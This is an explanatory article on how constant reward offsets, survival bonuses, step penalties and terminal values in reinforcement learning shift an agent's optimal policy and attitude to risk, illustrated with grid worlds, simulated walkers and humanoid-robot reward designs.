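# Reward offsets, step penalties and reference points: how they set an agent's attitude to risk

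## Rewards, returns and why a utility scale has no fixed zero

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act so that its rewards add up to as much as possible. A reward is a number the agent receives after each step. The designer chooses these numbers, including where to put zero. Adding the same constant (an offset) to the reward of every step can reverse what an agent does and change how much danger it accepts along the way, even though the differences between rewards stay the same. By contrast, a theorem in expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, shows that adding a constant to every utility changes no choice.

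Suppose two designers build the same maze, with an exit three steps from the start, and the maze shuts after 100 steps. The first designer gives a reward of 1 for every step inside, and the second gives −1. Under the first scheme, walking straight out totals 3 and staying until the maze shuts totals 100, so a well-trained agent avoids the exit. Under the second, the same two plans total −3 and −100, so the agent goes straight to the exit. The schemes differ only by an offset of 2 per step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a grid-world version of this reversal, in which raising the reward per step from −1 to any positive number makes every optimal policy avoid the goal.

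Designers commonly give a positive reward for every step when the task is to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, and a negative one when the task is to get somewhere fast. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) lists grid worlds and three familiar benchmarks (CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot) as examples of a common setting in which every step earns the same reward. In tasks like these, designing the reward consists almost entirely of choosing where to put zero.

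### The decision process

The usual formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (in the maze, the agent's position), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each such transition. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

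An agent following a policy produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. With γ = 0.9, and with the closing time removed from the maze, three steps at +1 are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while an endless stay is worth 10. Discounting narrows the contrast between the two plans without removing it.

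Since chance usually plays a part, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories its policy might produce, weighted by their probability. An episode is one run from start to finish. Termination is a real end of the episode, after which the agent can earn no more reward. In many tasks the agent's actions determine when termination happens, so episodes have different lengths.

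### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In decision theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Choosing between lotteries requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just how they rank. Knox and colleagues show this with a decision process in which a safe action yields 0 and a risky action yields either a loss of 10 or a win, with equal chances. Whether the win is worth 9 or 11, winning ranks above playing safe, and playing safe ranks above losing. But the risky action has an expected reward of −0.5 if the win is worth 9 and +0.5 if it is worth 11, so the best action changes even though the ranking does not. Only preferences over lotteries reveal the sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

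In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions under which such preferences amount to maximising an expected number. Completeness means that any two lotteries can be compared, though they may be equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles. Continuity means that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if L is better than M, a coin toss between L and any third lottery N is better than a toss of the same coin between M and N. Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function U such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. U is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that the functions whose expectations rank lotteries this way are exactly those of the form aU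 + b, with a above 0.

The freedom in a and b comes from the way U is built. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) goes through the construction with four outcomes. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. An outcome in between gets p if it is exactly as good as a lottery with chance p of the best and chance 1 − p of the worst. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary. Starting from 37 and −5 would represent the same preferences, with every number in between rescaled to match. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise each have two arbitrary fixed points, but both put days in the same order from coldest to warmest.

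That b cannot change a choice takes two lines to prove:

E[aU + b] = aE[U] + b, because the probabilities in a lottery sum to 1.

The gap between two lotteries L and M is therefore a(E_L[U] − E_M[U]), which has the same sign as before, with b gone.

In the example with a win of 11, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, and playing safe has a utility of 0. Adding 100 to each outcome's utility changes the three values to 90, 100 and 111. The gamble's expected utility is then 100.5, still 0.5 more than the 100 from playing safe.

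### A constant per episode and a constant per step

The theorem assigns utilities to whole outcomes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that von Neumann and Morgenstern applied it to entire plays of a game. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding outcome is a trajectory. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that preferences over lotteries on a finite number of trajectories satisfy the axioms if and only if the expected value of some function from trajectories to real numbers represents them. The return is one such function. Under the theorem, then, adding the same constant to the return of every trajectory, a return-level constant, leaves the preferences unchanged. This is equivalent to giving the agent a fixed reward at the start of each episode.

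A reward offset can change which option the agent prefers, unlike a constant of any size added to every return. Without discounting, an offset of c adds cn to the return of an n-step trajectory, so the change depends on the trajectory's length. Suppose the safe option above takes three steps and the gamble takes one, whether the agent wins or loses. An offset of +1 raises the safe return from 0 to 3, the win from 11 to 12 and the loss from −10 to −9. The gamble now averages 1.5, so the agent chooses the safe option.

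The two kinds of constant coincide when all trajectories from a given state have the same length, because cn is then the same for all of them and their ranking doesn't change. Knox and colleagues say this holds for tasks with a fixed number of steps and tasks that never end. Most people's intuition that an offset is harmless probably comes from cases like these.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not mention steps, so they leave open the effect of a constant reward at each step. Later work has closed that gap by identifying a further condition on preferences that produces a reward per step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom they call additivity, which roughly lets an agent ignore the parts of a trajectory that are already fixed when it compares ways of completing the rest. With this axiom, the utility of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the utility of an empty trajectory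 is 0 by definition. The reward function is then unique up to positive scaling, which allows multiplying all rewards by 5 but not adding 5 to each.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion in a setting that also covers discounting. When there is no discount, its extra axiom requires that an agent facing an even chance of two histories not care which of them gets an additional step at its start. Its theorem also leaves the reward unique up to a positive scale factor, and the agent's preferences determine the discount.

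The constant b disappears because a per-step offset does not shift all utilities equally. It adds nothing to a history with no steps, and ten times as much to a history of ten steps as to a history of one. In the maze, the return under the second designer is −n. An offset of 0.5 changes it to −0.5n, which is half the old return, so the agent still hurries out. An offset of 2 changes it to +n, which is the old return multiplied by −1. The theorem requires a to be positive, and here it is negative, so the ranking of trajectories reverses. In tasks with varied rewards, an offset generally does not rescale the return at all.

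So two reward functions that differ by an offset generally represent different preferences, unlike Celsius and Fahrenheit, which are two scales for the same temperature. This doesn't make either function wrong, but a designer who moves the zero changes the goal, intentionally or not.

### Two meanings of risk attitude

Economists usually represent an attitude to risk by the curvature of a utility function. On this account, someone who refuses an even bet to win or lose $1,000 has a utility that falls more with the loss than it rises with the gain. A learning agent could similarly have a curved function of the return, but the standard agent maximises the expected return itself. In this sense it is risk-neutral by construction, and is indifferent between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10.

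A designer can build curvature, or something like it, into an agent's objective, but the best plan may then depend on past rewards. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent whose objective is the average return minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the agent prefers the second plan, and so turns down a reward of 1 whenever it has already received one. A policy based only on the current state cannot carry out this plan unless the designer adds the earlier reward to the state. No ordinary reward function on the original states would lead a risk-neutral agent to that plan.

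The other meaning concerns real outcomes such as crashes and safe arrivals. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat the return as the utility of a trajectory and then put the continuity axiom to work on it. Pick a bad outcome, a safe outcome that the agent can always secure, and a success. There is some probability of success at which the reward function is indifferent between the safe outcome and the gamble:

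G(safe) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(bad)

The remaining chance, 1 − p, is the implied risk tolerance: the highest chance of the bad outcome at which the reward function still prefers acting to the safe alternative, or at least ranks the two equal. Solving the equation gives

1 − p = (G(success) − G(safe)) / (G(success) − G(bad))

For the gamble with a win of 11 and a loss of 10, the tolerance is 11/21, or about 52%. Adding a constant to every return leaves it at 52%, because the constant cancels out of every difference in the formula. With the three-step safe option and a reward offset of +1, the tolerance falls to 9/21, or about 43%. The agent is still risk-neutral over returns, but it is less willing to risk the loss.

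An example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows how much the two meanings can differ. The paper assigns utilities to whole interaction histories, including histories that stop early. In what it calls a perilous environment, one action is safe and gives a reward of 1 per step. The other gives 2, but each time the agent takes it there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking the safe action is then worth 1 and always taking the perilous action is worth 2/3, so of these two policies the agent prefers the one with the smaller reward per step, and an observer might well call it cautious.

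If we subtract 3 from both rewards and still count an interaction that has ended as zero, the safe action gives a reward of −2 and the perilous one −1, and the two policies are worth −2 and −1/3. The agent now takes the perilous action at every opportunity, because ending early avoids further losses. Its preference switches at an offset of −0.5, where both policies are worth 0.5. The probabilities have not changed, and no term in the reward function refers to risk. The agent's attitude to risk depends on where zero is, so a designer can set it without noticing.

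## How a constant reward per step changes the best policy

Without discounting, an offset of c changes the return G of an episode with T rewards to G + cT. The agent maximises the expected value,

E[G + cT] = E[G] + cE[T],

so the offset works as a price on the expected length of the episode. With a negative c, each further step costs the agent something. With a positive c, each further step pays.

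How large must c be to change a decision? Suppose the original rewards favour a long plan over a short one. The short plan gives up an amount D of expected return but saves L steps on average. The two plans break even at

c = −D/L,

and at any lower offset the short plan wins. Often the short plan is worse only because it is more dangerous. D is then the extra probability of disaster multiplied by the gap in value between success and disaster, and a large enough living penalty will outweigh it. Survival bonuses work in the other direction: a long plan that gives up D and adds L steps wins once c exceeds D/L, however little it achieves in those steps.

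As the constant reward per step c becomes large, whether positive or negative, cE[T] outweighs the expected original return E[G]. An agent with a very large penalty per step ends the episode as quickly as it can on average, and the original rewards only affect its choice between policies that are equally quick.

With discounting, the offset adds a geometric series instead:

c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

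This sum never exceeds c/(1 − γ) in size, which is 10c for γ = 0.9 and 100c for γ = 0.99. It also flattens out as T grows, so the spread of possible lengths matters as well as their average. With γ = 0.9 and an offset of +1, an episode of exactly ten steps gains 6.5, while an even chance of one step or 19 steps, which also averages ten, gains only 4.8 on average. A discounting agent therefore has a reason to prefer episodes of predictable length when the offset is positive and unpredictable length when it is negative.

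Knox and colleagues identify two cases in which adding a constant reward per step is harmless because every policy gains the same amount. In the first, T is fixed whatever the agent does. In the second, episodes never end, so the gain is always c/(1 − γ).

A time limit alone doesn't guarantee episodes of equal length, because the agent may be able to end an episode sooner. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) describes simulated walking and running tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, an episode ends only at the time limit of 1,000 steps. In Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid, a fall also ends it. An offset therefore cannot change which policy is best over a full HalfCheetah episode, but it can in the other four tasks.

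### Two routes to an exit

Consider an exit worth +1 with two routes to it. The safe route takes seven steps. The short route takes three, but with probability q it ends in a pit worth −1 instead of at the exit. All other rewards are zero until the designer adds an offset of c to every step. Without discounting, the expected returns are

safe: 1 + 7c

short: (1 − q) − q + 3c = 1 − 2q + 3c.

The short route gives up 2q in expected reward but saves four steps, so it is better when c is below −q/2. If one agent in ten falls into the pit (q = 0.1), any penalty larger than 0.05 per step makes the short route better.

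The result implies that an agent with an offset of c tolerates any chance of the pit up to −2c. That is 2% for a penalty of 0.01, 10% for 0.05 and 50% for 0.25. At a penalty of 0.5 it reaches 100%, because walking into the pit on purpose returns −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, the same as the safe route's 1 − 3.5 = −2.5. With a larger penalty, the agent prefers a certain pit after three steps to a certain exit after seven. With an offset of zero or more, it never prefers the short route if q is above zero.

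Discounting complicates this, because it also favours shorter routes. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the seventh step has a weight of 0.53 and a reward on the third step a weight of 0.81. If q is 0.1 and there is no offset, the safe route is worth 0.53 and the short one 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65, so the agent risks the pit even without a living penalty. A positive offset c adds 5.22c to the value of the safe route but only 2.71c to that of the short route, so the safe route is better once c exceeds about 0.047.

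But a positive offset also gives the agent a reason never to leave. An agent one step from the exit gets a return of 1 + c if it leaves, and no later bonuses, because the usual objective counts everything after termination as zero. If it stays forever, it gets c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c. Staying is better when 10c > 1 + c, which holds when c is above about 0.11.

Staying for a while and then leaving is never the uniquely best plan. Leaving one step later is worth c + 0.9(1 + c), which exceeds 1 + c only when c is above about 0.11, the same threshold above which the agent never leaves. If delaying by one step is better, delaying by another is better too. The designer of this small task therefore has only a narrow range, between 0.047 and 0.11, in which the agent walks safely to the exit. Below that range it risks the pit, and above it the agent never goes to the exit.

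For an exit reward of 1, the general threshold is (1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 it is about 0.01, so a bonus per step of about one hundredth of the exit reward is enough to keep the agent from exiting. The threshold falls as the agent gives more weight to the future.

### Russell and Norvig's grid world

The best-known version of the effect opens the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in the third edition (2010) of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The world is a grid of four columns and three rows, with squares labelled (column, row) from the bottom left. The agent starts at (1,1). An exit worth +1 is in the top right corner at (4,3), and a pit worth −1 is directly below it at (4,2). A wall fills (2,2).

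The agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it runs into a wall or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is. Every square except the exit and the pit gives the same living reward, and rewards are not discounted.

Russell and Norvig use −0.04 as their standard value and then show the best policy for four ranges of the living reward. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, draws the policies square by square for a mirrored copy of the grid. The first two columns of the table below give the textbook's values and policies. The other two are for an agent at (3,1), two steps from the pit and three from the exit, and follow from the transition probabilities.

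| Living reward | Best policy | Chance of ending in the pit from (3,1) | Average steps from (3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoids the exit and the pit for ever | 0% | No end |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk at all | 0% | 10.3 |
| −0.04 | Takes the long way round the wall | 2.6% | 8.4 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortcut past the pit | 14% | 3.8 |
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest way out, even the pit | 99% | 2.5 |

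Six more policies are optimal for other ranges. The penalty for the pit and the slipperiness of the floor are the same in every row, yet the probability of ending in the pit ranges from zero to almost one.

The threshold of −0.0221 is another case of −D/L, and it comes from the corner square (4,1), directly below the pit. An agent there can try to walk left, towards the long way round. Each attempt moves it left with probability 0.8, slips it up into the pit with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it in place, so it ends in the pit one time in nine. The agent can instead push down against the edge of the grid. This never leads to the pit, but the agent slips left to safety only one time in ten, so it takes ten steps on average to leave the corner.

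Walking left lowers the expected exit value by 2/9, or 0.222, because one time in nine the agent gets −1 instead of +1. It also saves about 10.03 steps. Dividing the first number by the second gives a break-even penalty of 0.0221 per step. If the penalty is smaller than that, the agent does best to push against the wall and wait for a lucky slip.

For the harshest living rewards, Gao's drawing differs from the textbook in one square. Russell and Norvig write that the agent heads for the nearest exit even if it is the pit, but in Gao's drawing an agent at (3,2), right beside the pit, still turns towards the +1. Solving for that square shows that going straight into the pit gives up 1.53 in exit value and saves 0.93 of a step, so the two choices break even at a living reward of about −1.65. Gao's arrow is therefore correct only for living rewards between that value and the textbook's threshold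 of −1.6284.

If the living reward is positive and there is no discounting, an agent that never leaves collects an infinite return. Russell and Norvig warn that the standard algorithms for solving such problems can then fail, and they give this as a good reason to use discounting.

### Survival bonuses in simulated walkers

The best policy in the grid world can be calculated exactly, but a robot's controller has to be learned, and learning may stop well short of the best policy. Experiments on robots therefore mix two effects of the constant: it changes which policy is best and which policies a learning algorithm is likely to find.

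In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained controllers for a standard set of simulated bodies by making random changes to the controllers' parameters and keeping what worked. Four of the tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid) give a survival bonus at each step until the body falls over. Humanoid's bonus is 5 per step, so a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps gets 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. If it topples forward at the very end, it gets slightly more than 5,000.

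This undermined the usual way of measuring progress, which was to compare algorithms by how soon they reached a set return. Earlier studies had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 for Humanoid, but an agent that stands still passes the first and comes close to the second. Mania and colleagues argued that neither threshold was meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000.

The bonus also interfered with training. The search kept finding controllers that stood still for a thousand steps, which Mania and colleagues thought were probably local optima, meaning policies that no small change improves. Standing still was not the best policy, since their method eventually found controllers with average returns above 11,500, of which at most 5,000 can come from the bonus.

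A hypothetical example shows why the search got stuck. Suppose a beginner's gait earns 0.5 per step for moving forward, on top of the bonus, and has probability p of falling halfway through the episode. Its expected return is 5,500 − 2,750p, against 5,000 for standing still, so it is an improvement only if p is below 18%. Without the bonus, its expected return is 500 − 250p, against roughly zero for standing still, so the gait is better even if it always ends in a fall. Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training and put it back to evaluate the finished controllers.

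Reda and colleagues tested the effect of the bonus's size by training Walker2D, a two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane, ten times each with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. They then scored all the controllers without any bonus. The default value of 1 did clearly best. With 5, the walker balanced and never stepped forward. With 0, the algorithm had too much trouble discovering a basic gait, and the walker typically failed by falling forward, which earns a little reward for forward speed before the episode ends.

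The two studies seem to disagree about setting the bonus to zero, which made training work in one and fail in the other. They used different simulators and reward functions, but the learning algorithms probably matter more. Mania and colleagues changed a controller's parameters and judged it by its whole episode, with no randomness in its actions. Reda and colleagues used TD3, which learns from individual steps and explores by adding noise to the actions. Mania and colleagues guessed that the bonus was meant to help controllers with random actions, which keep moving whether or not they have learned to. The Walker2D result fits that guess, but it comes from one algorithm on one fairly simple body, so it can't confirm it.

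Reda and colleagues also found that the trap depends on how easy it is to stand still. In another experiment, the controller chose target angles for the joints instead of forces. A constant set of angles was then enough to hold a standing pose, and training got stuck in that pose more often. They avoided this without changing the reward, by first training the walker from a wider variety of starting poses and returning to the normal start once it had mastered a basic gait.

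### A penalty for every step until the goal

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, studied the opposite constant, where the agent's only reward is −1 on every step until it reaches the goal. Many researchers considered such tasks too hard to learn, because every step earns the same reward until the agent happens to reach the goal.

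One experiment compared three ways of specifying the same task, in which a simulated two-joint arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. The first reward was the negative distance to the target, with +1 for each step inside it. The second was +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. Both used episodes of exactly 1,000 steps. The third was −1 per step, and the episode ended when the fingertip reached the target at almost zero speed.

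Agents with the −1 reward learned more slowly and less steadily than the distance-trained agents. But across 30 trained agents per version of the task, they eventually reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed inside the target for longer. On the hard version, they beat the distance-trained agents even when scored by the distance reward. Vasan and colleagues then used the same scheme on four real robots, which learned from scratch to reach targets using camera images within two to three hours.

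None of these agents learned the equivalent of jumping into the pit, because only reaching the goal stops the penalties. If the time limit runs out, the arm moves to a new starting position, the goal stays where it was, and the penalties keep adding up, with an extra one for the reset. At −1 per step, an agent that times out three times at 100 steps, with a penalty of 20 each time, and then needs 25 more steps to reach the goal has a return of −385. If a collision or an emergency stop also ended the episode, a robot 200 steps from the goal would, with the same step penalty, get a return 199 points higher by stopping at once than by finishing the task.

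The scheme also has a practical limit, because an agent that never reaches the goal by chance receives only −1 and has nothing to learn from. Vasan and colleagues found that the number of times an untrained agent hits the target predicts whether training will succeed. For the real robots, they chose the time limit with the aim of getting more than ten hits in the first 20,000 steps.

### Survival terms in 2026

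The robots have improved a great deal in the two to eight years since these experiments, but their reward functions still include constants. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives a reward of up to 4.5 for following a reference motion and a flat 1.0 for survival, both scaled by the length of a time step. *Ada-BFM* (2026), on humanoids that interact with objects and terrain, also gives survival a weight of 1.0, and withholds it only if the episode ends for a reason other than the time limit.

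The weight on the survival bonus varies widely. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the "alive" term for a walking humanoid to only 0.05. But the same reward also gives up to 1.8 for staying upright and up to 1 for keeping the body at the right height, and a robot can collect both by standing still. Any term that is positive whenever the robot is on its feet acts partly as a survival bonus, even if it is called something else.

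*Echo in the Steps* (2026), on humanoid parkour, gives its robot a larger bonus for being alive, 3.0 per step. To offset this, a separate term called "Don't Wait" subtracts 1.5 when the robot has a command to move forward but stands still, and more when it drifts backwards. A robot that stands still despite the command keeps a net 1.5 per step from these two terms, which is less than it would get without the penalty but still better than falling.

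Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Light-Loco-Parkour* that on the hardest terrain, such as stepping stones and balance beams, a robot controller trained from scratch tends to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid falling. With their basic reward for matching a commanded speed, it kept stopping and never crossed.

The weights in their reward make halting attractive, even without a separate survival bonus. A robot that stops when commanded to walk straight ahead still earns 2.0 per step for not turning and up to 1.1 for staying upright, or 3.1 in all. Walking at the commanded speed adds 2.0, bringing the total to 5.1. If we ignore the penalties and assume that a fall forfeits all later reward, crossing the stepping stones is worthwhile only if the chance of falling is at most roughly (5.1 − 3.1)/5.1, or 39%. The true limit is lower, because a stationary robot also gets partial credit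 for speed. A robot early in training presumably falls more often than that, so it would do better to stop.

Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 for any forward speed between 30% and 150% of the commanded speed, so the robot can slow down for an obstacle and still earn the bonus. By the same rough estimate, this raises the limit to (6.6 − 3.1)/6.6, or 53%. They could have lowered the value of standing still instead, but the reward terms that contribute to that value also train the robot to keep its balance.

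### When a deliberate constant is defensible

Designers can fairly say that they include most of these constants on purpose. For example, *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a system for humanlike walking from the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics, includes a constant survival term to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

Keeping the total positive matters most early in training. A typical walking reward contains many penalties, such as for jerky actions, strained joints or slipping feet, and an untrained controller incurs all of them. Suppose they come to −0.5 per step. Staying upright for 1,000 steps then returns −500, while falling and ending the episode after 20 steps returns −10, so the controller learns to fall. A bonus of 1 per step changes the two returns to +500 and +10. Reda and colleagues call this bonus a critical form of guidance for learning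 to walk, although their own results show that an excessive bonus can do harm.

The strength of this defence depends mainly on what ends an episode. In the walking tasks, an episode ends with a fall or at the time limit, so there is no good ending for a survival bonus to discourage. In the reaching tasks of Vasan and colleagues, only success ends an episode, so a living penalty can't make a bad ending attractive. The grid world has both an exit and a pit. A positive constant there keeps the agent from the exit, and a negative one makes the pit more acceptable, so the designer has to work out how much risk the agent will take at a given value.

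The size of a survival bonus matters even when the bonus suits the task. It never makes falling attractive, but it raises the value of standing still relative to any manoeuvre that might fail. The Walker2D robot learned to walk with a bonus of 1 and stood still with a bonus of 5. The designer can estimate this danger beforehand by comparing the robot's reward for doing nothing with its expected reward for attempting the task at a beginner's failure rate. Subtracting the bonus when scoring the result, as Reda and colleagues did, at least stops a motionless robot from passing for a successful one. All of this assumes that someone chose the constant and knows its value, which is often untrue when the reward function is learned from data.

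## What the agent is assumed to receive after an episode ends

An offset can change which policy is best because the agent stops receiving it when the episode ends. The usual objective counts everything after termination as zero, which is worse than continuing if the agent expects another 50 in reward and better if it expects −50. Raising all the rewards therefore makes ending less attractive relative to continuing, and lowering them makes it more attractive, unless the designer also changes the value of ending.

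### The absorbing state

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0 each time. An episode that ends after three steps is then an infinite trajectory with three ordinary rewards followed by zeros.

If an offset of c is added only to rewards received before the episode ends, the return of a T-step episode rises by c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which depends on T. If the offset also applies in the absorbing state, the return rises by a further γ^T c/(1 − γ). The total increase is then c/(1 − γ) for every T, so the offset no longer affects any choice.

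In the earlier example, an agent one step from an exit worth 1 stayed for ever at γ = 0.9 if the offset was above about 0.11. If the absorbing state also gives the offset, leaving is worth 3 and staying is worth 2 at an offset of 0.2, so the agent leaves.

### A bonus per step is a fine for ending

The Bellman equation makes this exact. It defines the value V(s) of a state s, meaning the best expected return from there on, in terms of the next reward r and the value of the next state s′. With a constant b added to every reward before termination, it reads

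V(s) = max E[r + b + γV(s′)], with V(end) = 0,

where the maximum is over the agent's actions. Now define U(s) = V(s) − b/(1 − γ) for every state, including the end, and substitute:

U(s) + b/(1 − γ) = max E[r + b + γU(s′) + γb/(1 − γ)].

Since b + γb/(1 − γ) equals b/(1 − γ), the constants on the two sides cancel. This leaves

U(s) = max E[r + γU(s′)], with U(end) = −b/(1 − γ).

This is the Bellman equation for the original rewards with a lower terminal value, and the same actions achieve the maximum in both versions. Adding b to every reward therefore has the same effect on choices as keeping the original rewards and lowering the terminal value by b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, a bonus of 1 per step is equivalent to lowering the terminal value by 20, and a penalty of 1 per step is equivalent to raising it by 20.

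The fine applies one step after the last action, so it is equivalent to subtracting 19 from the final reward, whether the ending is good or bad. If all other original rewards are zero, the agent will use a successful exit only if the original reward for it is more than 19.

The fine also sets how much risk the agent accepts. Suppose the agent has one chance to collect a reward of 1, but collecting it may end the episode, and all other original rewards are zero. Without the bonus, the agent loses nothing if the episode ends, so it accepts any risk. With a bonus of 1 per step, it accepts at most a 1 in 19 (5.3%) chance of ending. If a designer keeps that bonus but raises the discount factor γ to 0.99, perhaps to make the agent plan further ahead, the fine rises to 100 and the limit falls to about 1%, roughly a fifth of what it was.

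### When zero is too generous

Programmers often treat zero as a neutral value for the end of an episode because the agent knows nothing about what comes afterwards. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) argues that zero is neutral only if the rewards average zero. When the rewards are all negative, zero is too high a value for every ending the agent has reached, including failures.

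One of his tests used a simulated double pendulum that the agent has to keep upright. The original rewards are positive, at most 10 per step, and the episode ends if the pendulum falls. He trained 12 agents on these rewards and 12 more after subtracting 10 from each reward. With a variant of SAC, a widely used learning algorithm, the first group averaged 8,662 on the original scale and the second averaged 35.5, which means the second group's pendulum fell after about four steps.

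Kobayashi describes this as a collapse of learning and states that the offset should leave the optimal policy unchanged. This is true only if the offset continues after the fall. The best controllers in the study scored about 9,358 over 1,000 steps. Subtracting 10 per step turns that score into −642 and the score for falling after four steps into −4.5. The agents that fell had probably learned the right policy for a badly designed reward.

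His remedy is to estimate what the agent would have earned after the ending, then deliberately lower that estimate. With this change, the SAC-based agents averaged 8,132 on the shifted rewards. Using the estimate without lowering it gave 6,443 with SAC but only 61 with a variant of PPO, another common algorithm, so lowering it seems to matter for some methods.

He also tried the three treatments on a real robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar, which had to learn to swing in sync. All its rewards were negative, and an episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. With a terminal value of zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. Only the lowered estimate produced the swinging motion, but he ran just three trials of each treatment.

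This approach suits a task where most endings are failures. When an ending means success, lowering its value penalizes the agent for succeeding, and Kobayashi accepts that this delays learning somewhat.

### The terminal value as a setting

*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposes tuning the terminal value, because designers often care about the total return while algorithms maximise the discounted return, and the two can favour opposite policies.

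Their example has two rooms, A and B, and an exit. The agent gets a reward of −1 for moving from A to B, staying in A, or leaving from B, and a reward of γ for moving from B back to A. With γ = 0.9, each lap between the rooms adds up to −0.1, so an agent that never leaves has an undiscounted return of minus infinity. But an agent in B that discounts by 0.9 values a lap at 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. It values leaving at −1, so it circles for ever.

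A terminal value above 1/γ, which is about 1.11 when γ is 0.9, makes leaving the better choice. Yin and colleagues use 2/γ, and the agent then leaves under both objectives. Raising γ alone never makes the agent leave in their example, because the reward for moving back is defined as γ and rises with it. If that reward stayed at 0.9, a discount factor above about 0.97 would also make the agent leave.

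They prove a sharper result for deterministic tasks in which every step earns the same reward r. If r is positive, the discounted and total returns rank policies identically when the terminal value is below r/(1 − γ), and in the opposite order when it is above. If r is negative, the two cases swap.

To test this, they trained agents with γ = 0.99 on CartPole, where the agent earns 1 per step for balancing a pole, and set the terminal value just above the threshold, at 100.1. The A2C algorithm, which had kept the pole up for the full 500 steps with a terminal value of zero, now dropped it within ten steps. A second algorithm, DQN, also did worse than with zero, though its episodes still lasted more than 100 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent loses 1 per step until it swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height, both algorithms finished in under 100 steps with a terminal value of zero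 but never finished with −100.1.

At the threshold, ending and continuing are worth the same. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) mentions a convention that can produce this tie, which is to value termination at r/(1 − γ), where r is the last reward, as if the agent kept receiving that reward forever. Offsets are then harmless because they shift the value of ending along with every other value. But under this convention every policy in CartPole would have a return of 100, so the agent would have no reason to balance the pole. At γ = 0.9, an exit reward of 1 would count as 10. A reward function that is immune to offsets can be wrong, because the designer still has to decide how good or bad each ending is. Some methods that learn rewards from demonstrations also learn the absorbing state's reward.

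### Time limits

Many training episodes stop only because they reach a time limit, which is called truncation to distinguish it from termination. The task itself would go on, so it is a mistake to count future reward as zero.

The difference between termination and truncation matters for algorithms that bootstrap, meaning they learn the value of a state partly from the estimated value of the next one. The learning target is r + γV(s′) after an ordinary step and r after termination. After truncation it should still be r + γV(s′), because the agent could have continued from s′.

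Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show what goes wrong in a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1 and standing still is free. Episodes start in a random square and stop at a goal or after three steps. They trained three agents:

- The standard agent treats the time limit as termination and doesn't know how much time is left. It always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time.
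- The time-aware agent also treats the limit as termination but can see the remaining time. It goes to the nearest goal if it can reach it and otherwise stands still.
- The third agent bootstraps at the time limit. It always heads for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy if the task has no limit.

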